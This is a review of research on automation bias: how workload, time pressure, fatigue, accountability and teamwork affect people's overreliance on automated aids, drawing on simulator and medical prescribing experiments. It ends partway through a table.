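# How workload, time pressure, fatigue, accountability and teamwork affect overreliance on automated aids

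## Automated aids, the errors they cause, and how a working condition can change them

An automated aid alerts, diagnoses or recommends but leaves the decision to a person. Examples include cockpit warning displays, spell checkers, programs that mark suspicious areas on a mammogram and chatbots that propose an answer. Organisations usually introduce aids to reduce human error, and an aid that is right most of the time generally does so. But people who have an aid tend to use its output instead of searching for and weighing information themselves. Psychologists in the 1990s named this habit automation bias, and it causes errors that someone without the aid would seldom make.

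An omission error is a failure to respond to a problem because the aid did not flag it. For example, someone types "form" instead of "from" in a letter, the spell checker doesn't mark it because "form" is a real word, and they send the letter uncorrected. A commission error is following an aid's wrong advice despite available information that contradicts it, as when a driver follows the navigation system's directions past a visible no-entry sign.

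Professionals make these errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alerting display showed a false engine fire warning. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all of them shut the engine down anyway, then wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

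Those pilots skipped verification, which means checking an aid's output against independent information before acting on it. Complacency is a more lasting form of this lapse, in which a person checks an automated system less often than its failures warrant. For example, a driver whose car has a blind-spot light and who no longer glances over their shoulder is complacent, even in a year without an accident.

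Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish a weak form of automation bias, in which people follow the aid without consulting easily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know of the evidence and follow the aid anyway. They also hold that an error made under an unreasonable workload may not count as automation bias at all. Their example is the Israeli military's Lavender system, which proposes targets. They argue that if analysts had only seconds for each target, the resulting killings were due to wrongful use of the system rather than bias in the analysts. This distinction matters for any study of working conditions, because a short deadline can remove the chance to check as well as the inclination. The broader term overreliance covers both cases, since it means following the aid when it is wrong, for whatever reason.

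Task load, time pressure, accountability, fatigue and working with a partner might each make overreliance more or less common. Task load is the number and difficulty of the tasks a person must do at the same time. Time pressure means having less time than a person needs to do the task carefully, such as ten minutes for a fifteen-minute job. Accountability is the expectation of having to justify one's decisions to someone else, as when a nurse knows that the doctor will ask for reasons. Researchers have proposed that these conditions affect overreliance through attention, the sense of responsibility and the wish to save effort, but experiments are needed to show whether each condition has any effect.

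### Three simulators

Much of the classic evidence comes from three computer simulations. Each has participants do several tasks at once and lets the experimenter decide exactly when the aid fails.

The Multi-Attribute Task Battery came out of NASA. Comstock and Arnegard (1992), in *The multi-attribute task battery for human operator workload and strategic behavior research*, built it so that people who are not pilots could do work resembling a flight crew's. Vogl, McCurry and colleagues (2024), in *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery*, describe the four tasks as they appear in a recent version:

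- watching a row of lights and pressing a button when one comes on;
- retuning a radio when a recorded voice reads out a new frequency;
- using a joystick to hold a drifting circle inside a square;
- switching pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at a set level, while some of the pumps break down.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) dropped the radio task and adapted the other three so that the computer could perform any of them. In their complacency experiments, the computer monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults automatically. It occasionally missed a fault, which the participant then had to notice and correct. This kind of automation makes no recommendations, so it can lead to omission errors but not commission errors.

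W/PANES (Workload/PerformANcE Simulation), another NASA program, divides the screen into four quadrants. In one, the participant uses a joystick to keep a moving target centred, which takes most of their attention. In another, a small square travels across a map, and the participant presses a red or blue button each time it passes a waypoint of that colour. A third shows gauges that occasionally drift into a red zone and return to normal after ten seconds if the participant doesn't react. The last shows prompts from the automated aid, which report events and recommend responses. The aid can fail by giving no prompt when an event occurs, or by giving a wrong one, such as reporting that a gauge is in the red when it reads normal.

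In AutoCAMS, the participant acts as a control-room operator for the simulated life-support system of a remote space capsule. The system keeps oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within a target range. It runs by itself until one of nine malfunctions occurs, such as a leaking or blocked valve. Then a master alarm comes on and a clock starts. The participant has to find the cause and pick the matching repair order from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, and until it is complete the participant controls the affected subsystem by hand. After a wrong order, the alarm stays red and the manual work continues. Meanwhile, the participant must also record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon to confirm the communication link.

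The aid in AutoCAMS displays a diagnosis together with the alarm. More highly automated versions also list the steps to take, or carry them out once the participant agrees. The aid fails by giving a wrong diagnosis, typically only once, after a long run of correct ones. The readings that would reveal the error stay hidden until the participant clicks on them (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*). Each click shows one reading for ten seconds, and most diagnoses take two to four readings to verify.

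This makes AutoCAMS unusually informative because the experimenter can see which readings a participant opened before sending the repair order. Manzey and colleagues summarise two earlier studies in which 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of these people had not looked up everything they needed, and only a minority of the participants who had done so made the error. However, their own experiments suggest that some people open the contradictory reading and fail to take it in, so a record of clicks cannot confirm that someone checked the diagnosis.

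The simulators also differ in how much effort it takes to check the automated aid. In W/PANES the gauges and the map are always on the screen, so a person can check with a glance. In AutoCAMS, checking takes several clicks and some reasoning about valves. A tired or hurried person would probably stop checking sooner in AutoCAMS, so a result from one simulator may not apply to the other.

### Eighty students, with and without an aid

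People miss events even without an aid, so measuring an aid's effect on missed events requires a comparison with people who don't have one. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) made this comparison using W/PANES in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, and Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates, half with an aid and half without, each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. The flights contained 100 events. The aid gave no prompt for six of these and a wrong directive for another six. The experimenters had told the aided group that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

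Of the six events without a prompt, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, while students without it missed 0.18. The scoring was lenient, since any reaction, even pressing the wrong button, counted as noticing. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none.

And yet the aided group did better overall, with 88.67% of events correct against 83.68%. The averages show how both things can be true:

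| Events | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave a correct prompt | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Aid gave no prompt | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Aid gave a wrong directive | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The "about 6" follows by subtraction from the other figures, and it is plausible because students without an aid had no wrong directive to follow. So with the aid, students made about 11 more correct responses where it worked and about 6 fewer where it failed. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, unaided participants outperformed aided ones on a monitoring task. That is true for the events on which the aid gave no prompt, but not for the session as a whole.

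The aided group missed a mean of 2.44 of the six unprompted events, or 41%, so its accuracy was 59%. In the discussion section of the NASA report, Skitka mistakenly gives it as 65%. The mean is the figure to use because Aviation Today, reporting on the journal paper, gives 41% missed with the aid and 3% without, and the column of averages above adds up to 88.67 only if the mean is right. The 65% probably comes from the commission errors, since 3.92 out of six is 65%.

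On average, these students underestimated the aid's reliability. They guessed that it correctly alerted them to 81% of events, when the actual figure was 94%. The aid also didn't make the session feel easier, since students with and without it rated the tasks equally difficult and reported equal effort.

How far the net benefit generalises depends on the failure rate. This aid failed on 12 events in 100, which is a high rate. If students had behaved the same way at other failure rates, the aid would have caused as many errors as it prevented once it failed on roughly one event in five. That calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but in a real cockpit an unnoticed fire is much worse than a late radio call.

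The experiment has no true baseline for commission errors, because participants without the aid receive no directive to follow. An earlier cockpit study avoided this problem by giving the unaided pilots a paper checklist. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of the pilots using it did so, compared with 25% of those using the paper checklist. By those figures, the wrong advice accounts for 50 percentage points of error, and the other 25 would have occurred anyway.

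### What counts as evidence that a condition matters

A situational moderator is a working condition that changes how much an aid affects errors. Time pressure makes people worse at most tasks, with or without an aid, so if people with an aid make more errors when hurried, that alone does not show that hurry makes them rely on it more.

Suppose that people get 10% of cases wrong without an aid and 40% wrong when an aid gives them wrong advice. The wrong advice does 30 percentage points of harm. Under a deadline, unaided errors rise to 20% and errors under wrong advice rise to 50%. People now follow more bad advice, but the harm it does is still 30 points, because the deadline raised both error rates equally. The deadline has therefore not moderated the effect of the advice. It would have done so if errors under wrong advice had risen to 65%, because the harm would then have grown to 45 points.

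| | No deadline | Deadline, no moderation | Deadline, moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors without an aid | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Errors under wrong advice | 40% | 50% | 65% |
| Harm due to the advice | 30 points | 30 points | 45 points |

The quantity of interest is the difference between two differences, (65 − 20) − (40 − 10) = 15 points. To compute it, an experimenter needs results with and without the aid, each with and without the deadline. The same logic applies to omission errors, with the aid's missing prompt in place of the wrong advice. If everyone gets the aid and only the deadline varies, the experimenter can't distinguish the middle column from the right-hand one without data on unaided performance from another source.

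The conclusion drawn from such an experiment can depend on the scale used to compare errors. In the example with no moderation, wrong advice raises the error rate from 10% to 40% without the deadline and from 20% to 50% with it. Both increases are 30 percentage points, but errors are multiplied by four in the first case and by only two and a half in the second, so someone who compared ratios would conclude that the deadline made the advice less harmful. Percentage points are the better measure when the concern is how many additional cases go wrong. Sample size also matters. With separate groups of participants, detecting a difference between differences takes about four times as many people as detecting a simple difference of the same size, so a small study that finds no moderation has often not ruled it out.

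Another measure is how often people accept the aid's advice when it is correct. Reliance is how far a person's decisions follow the aid, whether the aid is right or wrong, and it can be too low as well as too high. Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance "misuse" and underuse "disuse". More recent research on algorithm aversion, which Jovchevski and colleagues discuss, finds that people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake sometimes reject its advice even when it outperforms them.

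A rule that reduces overreliance can still increase total errors. In a hypothetical example, an aid is right in 90 cases out of 100, and reviewers accept 95% of its correct advice and 40% of its wrong advice. Rejecting correct advice always leads to an error, and rejecting wrong advice never does. The reviewers then make 8.5 errors per 100 cases, 4.5 from rejecting correct advice and 4 from accepting wrong advice. A new rule makes them more suspicious, so they accept only 20% of the wrong advice but also only 85% of the correct advice. Overreliance halves, but total errors rise to 15.5 per 100 cases. An experimenter who tested only the cases with wrong advice would miss this increase and report a success.

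## Three accounts of why working conditions should matter

Researchers have proposed many reasons why a busy, hurried or tired person might stop checking an aid. Most involve limited attention, weak responsibility or the way people ration effort. This grouping is specific to this report, and researchers often combine the ideas. Separating them is useful because they sometimes lead to opposite predictions, for example about whether a tired person checks an aid less or more.

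### Limited attention

Checking an aid takes attention that other tasks also need. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey made this competition central to their 2010 review of research on complacency and automation bias, arguing that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and manual work draws attention away from the automation. Manual work draws attention because neglecting it quickly causes visible errors, as when the target in W/PANES drifts off centre, whereas an aid is usually right even when nobody checks it.

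Deadlines have a similar effect when a check takes several steps. Suppose someone has 30 seconds to order a repair, and verifying the aid's diagnosis takes four readings of four seconds each. They can finish the check if their other duties take 10 seconds, but if those duties take 20 seconds, they have time for only two readings and must either act on an incomplete check or miss the deadline.

Limited attention can also explain why some AutoCAMS participants seem to have opened the contradictory reading without taking it in, since a person can look at a number while thinking about something else. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of the same attentional process. They found both problems in experts as well as novices, and reported that practice and instructions did not eliminate them. Limited attention fits that pattern better than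 ignorance of the aid's faults does.

If people neglect monitoring because another task needs their attention, they should do better on that other task. Skitka's experiment with eighty students can test this, because the students also had a continuous joystick task. Students with an aid missed far more of the events it gave no prompt for than students without one, but they kept the joystick target centred no better. This is weak evidence against the attention account, because with about forty students in each group, a modest improvement could have gone undetected. The aided students may also have given some of their attention to reading the prompts and responding to the prompted events, which they got right more often than the unaided students did.

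### Weak responsibility

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka suggested that an automated aid can reduce people's effort in the same way a human partner can. Someone who knows that a colleague is also watching the gauges may feel less obliged to watch them. Social psychologists call this social loafing, meaning that people put in less effort when they share a task than when they do it alone. Skitka says a working assumption of her research with Mosier is that people become less vigilant because they turn over responsibility for decisions to the automation.

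This account is most persuasive when people have attention to spare. If someone has nothing else to do and still doesn't glance at a gauge, other tasks can't be the reason. Organisations may also unintentionally encourage the handover. When a hospital buys a program to find suspicious areas on scans, a radiologist could reasonably infer that finding them is now partly the program's job.

If people check less because they don't feel answerable, making them answerable should restore checking, even if their workload stays the same. Asking staff to justify their decisions would also be cheaper for employers than hiring more staff. Adding a second person would be less likely to help, because each could leave the checking to the other as well as to the aid.

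A weak sense of responsibility explains why people follow an aid without looking for other information, because someone who has handed over a decision has little reason to gather evidence for it. It doesn't explain why people follow the aid even when they know of contrary evidence, unless they also think the aid is more likely to be right than they are. Holding these people accountable might do little to change their behavior, since they could sincerely defend following the aid.

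### Effort regulation

The psychologist Robert Hockey's compensatory control model (1997) describes how people manage their effort under strain. Borghetti, Curley and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid framework of fatigue*, describe it as a control system with a lower and an upper loop. The lower loop runs well-practised skills with little effort and no feeling of strain. An "effort monitor" compares performance with the person's own standard for the task. If performance falls short, control may pass to the upper loop. The person can then work harder, which keeps up the standard but causes discomfort, or lower the standard, which avoids the discomfort but makes the work worse. For example, a nurse who starts to misread labels late in a shift could read each label twice and go home exhausted, or settle for a less careful round.

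People make the extra effort if they consider the goal important enough, and otherwise adjust or abandon it, according to the model as summarised in *Quantifying the Motivational Effects of Cognitive Fatigue Through Effort-Based Decision Making* (2018). Someone with several tasks can protect the most important one while the others slip. *Cognitive Resilience to Psychological Stress in Military Personnel* (2022), a review, uses Hockey's term "latent decrements" for losses outside the main task, including missing things at the edge of one's attention and using mental shortcuts in less important work. A supervisor who measured only the main task might see no sign of strain.

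For automated aids, the prediction therefore depends on how important checking seems to the person. In AutoCAMS, the main task is to find and repair the fault. A tired participant might forget to record the carbon dioxide level but still verify the diagnosis as carefully as ever, or more carefully if they doubt their own alertness. Experiments that keep people awake overnight can test this. A pilot who regards flying by hand as the main task might instead keep flying carefully and accept whatever the warning display shows. This account gives a reason to expect that strain might increase checking, which limited attention and weak responsibility do not.

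This flexibility is also a weakness, because a defender of the model can explain either a fall or a rise in checking under strain by how important participants considered checking to be. A fair test has to set participants' priorities in advance, for example through instructions or pay, and measure performance on the less important tasks too. The clearest support for the model would be steady or increased checking combined with worse performance on those tasks.

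Researchers also disagree about whether people can run out of effort. The military review describes effort as a limited resource that prolonged or intense stress can deplete. Borghetti and colleagues instead treat fatigue as a growing conflict between wanting to reach a goal and wanting to be comfortable. If effort runs out, neither pay nor accountability will get people to resume checking the aid late in a long shift. If tired people are merely less willing to make the effort, a stronger reason to check might still work.

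Fatigue can also cause involuntary lapses. Borghetti and colleagues describe a computer model by Veksler and Gunzelmann in which tired people have "microlapses", gaps of tens of milliseconds in their control of what they are doing. Microlapses become more frequent the longer someone works. In the simple reaction task that Veksler and Gunzelmann modelled, the share of responses slower than half a second rose from 1% early on to more than 5% by the end. Such lapses would probably impair someone watching for brief signals more than someone opening readings at their own pace.

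Borghetti and colleagues combined this model with Hockey's by adding a measure of frontal brain activity, which they took as an index of motivation. The combined versions fitted people's responses at least as well as the lapse-only model. But the brain measure did not correlate with how much responses slowed over time, so the evidence that motivation causes the slowing is indirect.

### When a check is worth its cost

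All of these accounts assume that checking has a cost, so it helps to ask when the cost is worth paying. As a simple rule, checking pays when

chance that the aid is wrong × cost of the error > cost of checking.

Suppose that an aid is wrong in 2% of cases and each uncaught error causes a loss of 100 units. The expected loss from accepting an output unchecked is 0.02 × 100 = 2 units. Checking is worthwhile for someone who is otherwise idle and loses only 1 unit of time and effort by doing it, but not for someone who must neglect another task and so loses 3 units. Working conditions can therefore change whether checking is worthwhile even when the aid is equally reliable.

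The rule assumes that a check always reveals the error. If checks revealed it only half the time, each would be worth 1 unit, and even the idle person would gain nothing overall by checking.

The three accounts concern different parts of the rule. Competition for attention raises the effort of checking from 1 unit to 3. Weak responsibility reduces the share of the loss that people treat as their own concern. Someone who feels responsible for only 40 of the 100 units weighs an expected loss of 0.8 units against an effort of 1, and doesn't check even when idle. Accountability could bring the felt loss back up to 100 units, and the idle person would then check. A busy person would still be weighing 2 units against 3, and would check only if the felt loss exceeded 150 units. Accountability may therefore increase checking in a quiet experiment but not on a busy ward.

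Effort regulation can raise or lower the burden of checking. Strain raises it by making each check more tiring. But someone who has decided to let minor tasks go no longer worries about neglecting them, which can lower it. If the burden falls from 3 units to 1.5, checking becomes worthwhile again.

People also have to estimate how often the aid is wrong, and experience can mislead them. An aid that errs in 2% of cases still has about an even chance of producing 34 correct outputs in a row, so a morning without errors is weak evidence that it makes none. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on accident investigation, gives a railway example. In May 2015 a team of track workers near Doncaster walked back from a job unharmed along a line with trains running. They assumed it would be safe to do the same after lunch, and were nearly hit.

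On average, however, Skitka's students underestimated the aid's reliability, so overconfidence is not a good explanation for their behaviour. They gave their estimates after the session, so they may have trusted the aid more while using it. But if they already underestimated it then, under the rule they should have checked more often than its real failure rate warranted, especially as a check took only a glance.

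### Can it be right to check rarely?

The busy person in the example will sometimes make an error by following the aid. Over 100 cases, checking every output would use 300 units and prevent two errors, saving 200 units in total. The person therefore does better overall by skipping every check, even though both errors get through. An investigator who looked only at those two cases might call the person complacent.

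Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised this objection in 2000. They pointed out that a missed failure doesn't prove that someone monitored badly, because even the best schedule of checks on a highly reliable system would miss some failures. In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, they also objected that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for what may be a fault in the system's design. Gemma Innes-Jones, whose 2012 conference paper Aerossurance discusses, would drop the label and ask whether the person failed to perceive the risk or judged it acceptable. Better information might help someone who didn't perceive the risk. For someone who accepted it, making checks easier or giving them less to do may be more useful.

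Moray and Inagaki were right that missed failures alone don't establish complacency, but researchers can also measure how participants verify the aid's diagnoses and compare that with a standard. In AutoCAMS, for example, they can calculate what share of the necessary readings a participant opened, even when the aid was right. This share measures how complete a check was, and a complete check isn't always worth the effort. Still, a participant who skips readings after being told to verify every diagnosis is at least departing from the instructions.

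Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, used a standard based on costs. They modelled a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated, assigned costs to different ways of dividing attention, and calculated the best one. They then applied the model to data from earlier experiments. Participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored in a more costly way, which suggests inefficiency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which Bagheri and Jamieson considered inconsistent with complacency. One would expect complacency to deepen, if anything, as the automation kept performing well.

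Their model also implied that the best way to divide attention did not depend on how reliable the automation was, whereas under the simple rule above, people should check a more reliable aid less often. Whether someone checks too little can therefore depend on which losses the researcher counts.

Checking an automated aid may not be worthwhile for a hurried employee, even when it is well worthwhile for the patient or passenger who would suffer from an error. In that case the employee may be responding sensibly to bad working conditions, and telling them to check more would only lead them to neglect another task.

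### What each account predicts

The table shows how each condition should affect checking if only one account were true. Less checking leads to more overreliance only when the aid is wrong and a check would have revealed it. Bold type marks the two predictions in each row that conflict most clearly, which an experiment could therefore best tell apart. Hockey's model concerns how one person manages their own goals, so it gives no clear prediction about working with a partner.

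| Condition | Limited attention | Weak responsibility | Effort regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher task load | **Less checking** | No change | **Checking holds up if it serves the main task, and otherwise falls** |
| Shorter deadlines | **Less checking, especially if a check takes several steps** | **No change, as long as there is still time to check** | People drop minor tasks first, and checking only if it seems minor |
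| Fatigue | **Less checking** | No change | **As much checking or more if it serves the main task, with worse performance on other tasks** |
| Accountability | **No change for someone with no attention to spare** | **More checking** | More checking, at the expense of other tasks |
| A second person | **Each checks as much as they would alone, so the pair catches more errors** | **Each checks less, so the pair gains little or nothing** | No clear prediction |

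## Does doing several tasks at once make people miss an aid's failures?

Experiments since the early 1990s have found that when an aid monitors for faults, people who have other work to do miss far more of the faults it fails to detect than people who only have to monitor. There is much less evidence that other work makes people follow an aid's wrong advice, and an experiment with 120 medical students found that neither interruptions nor longer cases had that effect.

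### One screen for two hours

In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) expected people to become dependent on an aid even when monitoring was their only job. They gave 40 students a simulated air traffic control screen with 16 aircraft on two flight paths. The students had 90 seconds to notice when two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude, so they had to keep comparing numbers across the screen. Half the students had an aid that announced these pairs. It missed two of the 24 pairs in the session, one in the first half hour and one near the end.

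Students with the aid caught 35 of the 40 conflicts it missed (20 students with two conflicts each). Students without it caught 36 of the same 40. The aided students were slower to respond at the aid's first failure, taking an average of 28.2 seconds, compared with 14.1 seconds for the unaided group. At the second failure the times were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, a difference that was not statistically significant. Thackray and Touchstone had predicted the opposite, that dependence would grow over the session. The first failure may have made the aided students more watchful. The experimenters had also told them that backing up the aid was an important part of their job, which Thackray and Touchstone thought might have kept them attentive.

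This is weak evidence that the aid was harmless. Everyone caught the first conflict, so the comparison depends on the second, which 15 of the 20 aided students and 16 of the 20 unaided students caught. With groups that small, the experiment would probably have missed even a true difference of 25 percentage points. But the result rules out a general collapse in monitoring like the one other experimenters found when they added more tasks.

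### Three tasks at once

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, compared people whose only task was monitoring with people who also had to track a target and manage fuel by hand. They used their adapted version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, in which the computer monitors the engine gauges. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describe what appears to be the same multitask experiment in more detail.

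Twenty-four adults completed four half-hour sessions, with 16 gauge malfunctions every ten minutes. The computer usually caught the malfunction, showed a red light and corrected it within four seconds. When the computer missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that the pointer had shifted and press a key. For half of the participants, the computer's reliability stayed constant, at either 14 or 9 of the 16 malfunctions caught every ten minutes. For the other half, it alternated between those two levels.

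Participants caught 33% of the malfunctions their aid missed when its reliability was constant, and 82% when its reliability varied. In a separate experiment, people whose only task was to watch the gauges caught nearly all the malfunctions the aid missed, however reliable it was.

To show that load changes an aid's effect, the experimenters also need to know how well people monitor under load without an aid. The practice session provides some evidence. Participants did all three jobs by hand for ten minutes, and both groups detected malfunctions at similarly high rates. So people monitored well with three jobs and no aid, or with one job and an aid, but poorly with three jobs and an aid. One would expect this pattern if load increases the harm an aid does.

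The comparison is flawed, however, because the instructions changed. During practice, the experimenters asked participants to give all three tasks equal attention. Once the computer took over the gauges, they told participants to focus on the other two tasks while still catching whatever the computer missed. Some of the fall in detection may therefore come from people following instructions. It would be useful to know how participants would have done if they had been told that the gauges were their most important job.

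A simple shortage of attention can't explain the results either. Participants with the variable aid had just as much to do, yet they caught most of its failures and did no worse at tracking or fuel management. Those with the constant aid could presumably have done the same. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the difference between the groups from psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device early on and keep it if the device's behavior doesn't change. How reliable the aid was mattered less than whether its reliability stayed constant. People whose aid missed seven malfunctions every ten minutes were no better at catching them than people whose aid missed two.

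For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the aid off, so participants had to respond to every malfunction themselves. The constant-reliability group improved but still did worse than the other group.

A worse aid could therefore produce a better overall result. The variable aid caught 72% of malfunctions on average. If its users caught 82% of the rest, person and computer together caught about 95%. With the aid that always caught 87.5%, users caught 33% of the rest, for a total of about 92%.

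### Rarer failures

These aids missed between one malfunction in eight and nearly one in two. No airline would accept a warning system that unreliable, so the result may not apply to good equipment. Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman addressed this in 1996 with automation that failed only once. About half of the participants who had other tasks caught the failure, and fewer caught it when it came late in the session.

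Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested automation with more realistic reliability. Their participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays, and they too had to detect a single automation failure, this time over three sessions. The more reliable the system was, the more people trusted it and the worse they monitored it. Their monitoring also declined as they gained experience with the system. People therefore probably caught a larger share of failures in the early experiments, where failures were frequent, than they would with reliable equipment. But since all of Bailey and Scerbo's participants had the flying task, we cannot tell from their studies how much of the problem was due to load.

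Failures that people are more likely to miss can still do less harm overall if they are rare enough. In the 1993 experiment, the better of the two constant aids missed 12.5 malfunctions in every 100, and if people caught a third of those, about 8 got through. With an aid that missed one malfunction in 1,000, only 0.1 in every 100 would get through, even if people caught none of them. That is a large improvement for most kinds of fault, but it may not be enough if a single missed fault can bring down an aircraft.

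Another possible explanation for the 1993 result is that the gauges were away from the centre of the screen, where people looked while they worked the joystick. In 1997 Indramani Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the gauges to the centre and repeated the experiment with 12 people. The six with the constant aid still monitored poorly, unlike the six with the variable aid. The groups were too small to show whether the move helped a little, but it clearly did not solve the problem.

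### Does an aid free attention for other work?

Skitka's students did not feel that the aid lightened their workload, and their tracking did not improve with it. Thackray and Touchstone likewise found no difference between students with and without the aid in reported tiredness, boredom, strain or effort.

In another experiment in the 1992 report, the computer took over one of the three tasks for ten minutes at a time, and participants did not have to step in when it made a mistake. They tracked the target better when the computer handled the gauges or the fuel, and responded to the gauges faster when it handled one of the other tasks. The benefit shrank with practice. Each group had only six people, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Still, an aid plausibly frees more attention when people can leave it alone than when they must catch its errors. A hospital that buys an aid to save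 time may therefore save little if staff must check everything it does.

In the reliability experiment, the group that missed more failures did no better at its other tasks. People may have stopped looking at the gauges because they had other tasks to do, without putting all the attention this freed into those tasks.

### Single tasks that are hard to check

People can over-rely on an aid even when they have only one task. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies of tasks that people could have done without the aid and where they could have checked its output. They found automation bias in single tasks too, typically ones where people had to diagnose a problem and checking the aid was complicated. Most researchers in the field had believed that it occurred only when people had several tasks.

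This suggests a rival explanation for some of the evidence, which is that people may miss an aid's failures because checking it takes too much effort. A second task is only one of the things that can increase that effort. In the 1993 experiment, people could check the computer by glancing at a pointer, but checking a diagnosis can be too much trouble even for someone with nothing else to do.

The review alone cannot establish this because the studies it compares used different aids, participants and tasks. Few of those studies reported a significance test against people working without an aid. Bailey and Scerbo provide better evidence because they varied the difficulty of monitoring directly, and they found that participants monitored worse when the displays demanded more thought. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) describes the easier displays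 as gauges with the danger zones marked. The harder display showed raw numbers, and participants had to remember the critical values for four kinds of measurement.

Everyone in those studies was also flying the simulated aircraft, so difficult checks may matter more when people are busy. Researchers could test this by giving some people easy checks and others hard ones, each with and without a second task. If hard checks alone cause most of the errors, giving people fewer tasks will help less than improving the display to make checking easier.

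### From missed faults to wrong advice

The monitoring result has influenced thinking about AI in medicine. The 2019 article *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* lists doing several tasks at once among the conditions in which users of decision support are least likely to catch its errors. It gives the example of a busy clinician who accepts a machine-learning system's confident but wrong prediction that a patient's risk of cancer is low.

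This is plausible, but advice differs from monitoring in a way that could matter. When an aid fails to report a fault, nothing on the screen prompts the person to check. They have to remember to, and other work can easily make them forget. Advice arrives when there is a decision to make, so even a busy person has an occasion to ask whether it is right. But they also have a ready answer, and accepting it gets them back to their other work sooner.

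Lyell and colleagues tested this with prescribing software. They gave nine patient cases each to 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree. In every case, one medicine on the list was dangerous for that patient. The students could look up any medicine in a drug reference built into the program. They worked without alerts in three cases and with correct alerts in another three. In the remaining three, the software failed to warn about the dangerous medicine and warned against a safe one.

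The experimenters also varied the difficulty, with three medicines to prescribe in simple cases and eight in complex ones. In some of the simple cases, the program interrupted students while they were reading the drug reference. They had to find three pieces of information and remember them to calculate a dose before they could go on. Students worked with and without alerts at each level of difficulty, so the experimenters could test whether load changed the harm done by faulty alerts.

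| | Simple case | Simple case, interrupted | Complex case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine, no alerts | 45.8% | 54.8% | 48.3% |
| Prescribed it, faulty alerts | 79.2% | 79.3% | 75.0% |
| Harm due to the missing alert | 33.3 points | 24.5 points | 26.7 points |
| Withheld a safe medicine, no alerts | 3.3% | 6.0% | 12.5% |
| Withheld it, faulty alerts | 69.2% | 59.5% | 64.2% |
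| Harm due to the false alert | 65.8 points | 53.5 points | 51.7 points |

Lyell and colleagues found that neither complexity nor interruptions significantly changed the number of errors students made with faulty alerts. The alerts did a great deal of harm in all cases and, if anything, slightly less in the complex or interrupted ones.

There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. Without alerts, students missed the dangerous medicine about as often in complex cases as in simple ones, so the extra medicines may not have made the task hard enough. The interruption was also mild, because students never had to do two things at once and could return to a half-finished order that was still on the screen. The program interrupted only students who were reading the drug reference, and the analysis left out the others. That removed 36 students from the cases without alerts but only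 4 from those with faulty alerts, so the interrupted column compares slightly different groups. Finally, Lyell and colleagues chose the sample size to detect differences of 25 points or more between faulty alerts and none, so they could have missed a moderate change in that difference.

Records of what the students looked up suggest that complexity did affect their checking. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), which analyses the same experiment without the interrupted cases, reports that students who used the drug reference spent 33.6% of their time reading it in simple cases and 19.5% in complex ones. The median time was 5 minutes 25 seconds for complex cases, about twice the 2 minutes 45 seconds for simple ones. By a rough calculation, the students read for about a minute in either kind of case, but complex cases had eight medicines to cover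 instead of three.

They were nevertheless just as likely to open the page about the relevant medicine. But 45.9% of those who opened the page contradicting a false alert still withheld the safe medicine. These students had found the information they needed, but they may have read it carelessly or trusted the alert more than their own understanding of the page.

The same article summarises a 2018 analysis by Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera of how demanding the students found the work. Complex cases felt more demanding than simple ones, but the students who missed dangerous medicines reported a lower cognitive load than those who made no errors. A simple explanation is that checking is hard work, and students who skipped it had an easier time. The ratings cannot show whether skipping checks lowered the load or a lower load led students to skip checks. Testing that would require an experiment that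 changes the load.

### A second task alongside the advice

In *Effects of Secondary Task Modality and Processing Code on Automation Trust*, Phillips and Madhavan tested something closer to true multitasking. Eighty-one students looked for knives in X-ray images of luggage with an aid that was right 70% of the time. Each student screened 200 bags with a second task and 200 without one. For the second task, students counted how often a particular word or sound occurred in songs, or how often a particular word or symbol appeared in a text beside the image. Phillips and Madhavan measured how often students agreed with the aid.

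| Second task | Agreed when the aid reported a knife: without → with second task | Agreed when it reported none: without → with second task |
|---|---|---|
| Counting a word in songs | 74.0% → 70.3% | 70.2% → 66.8% |
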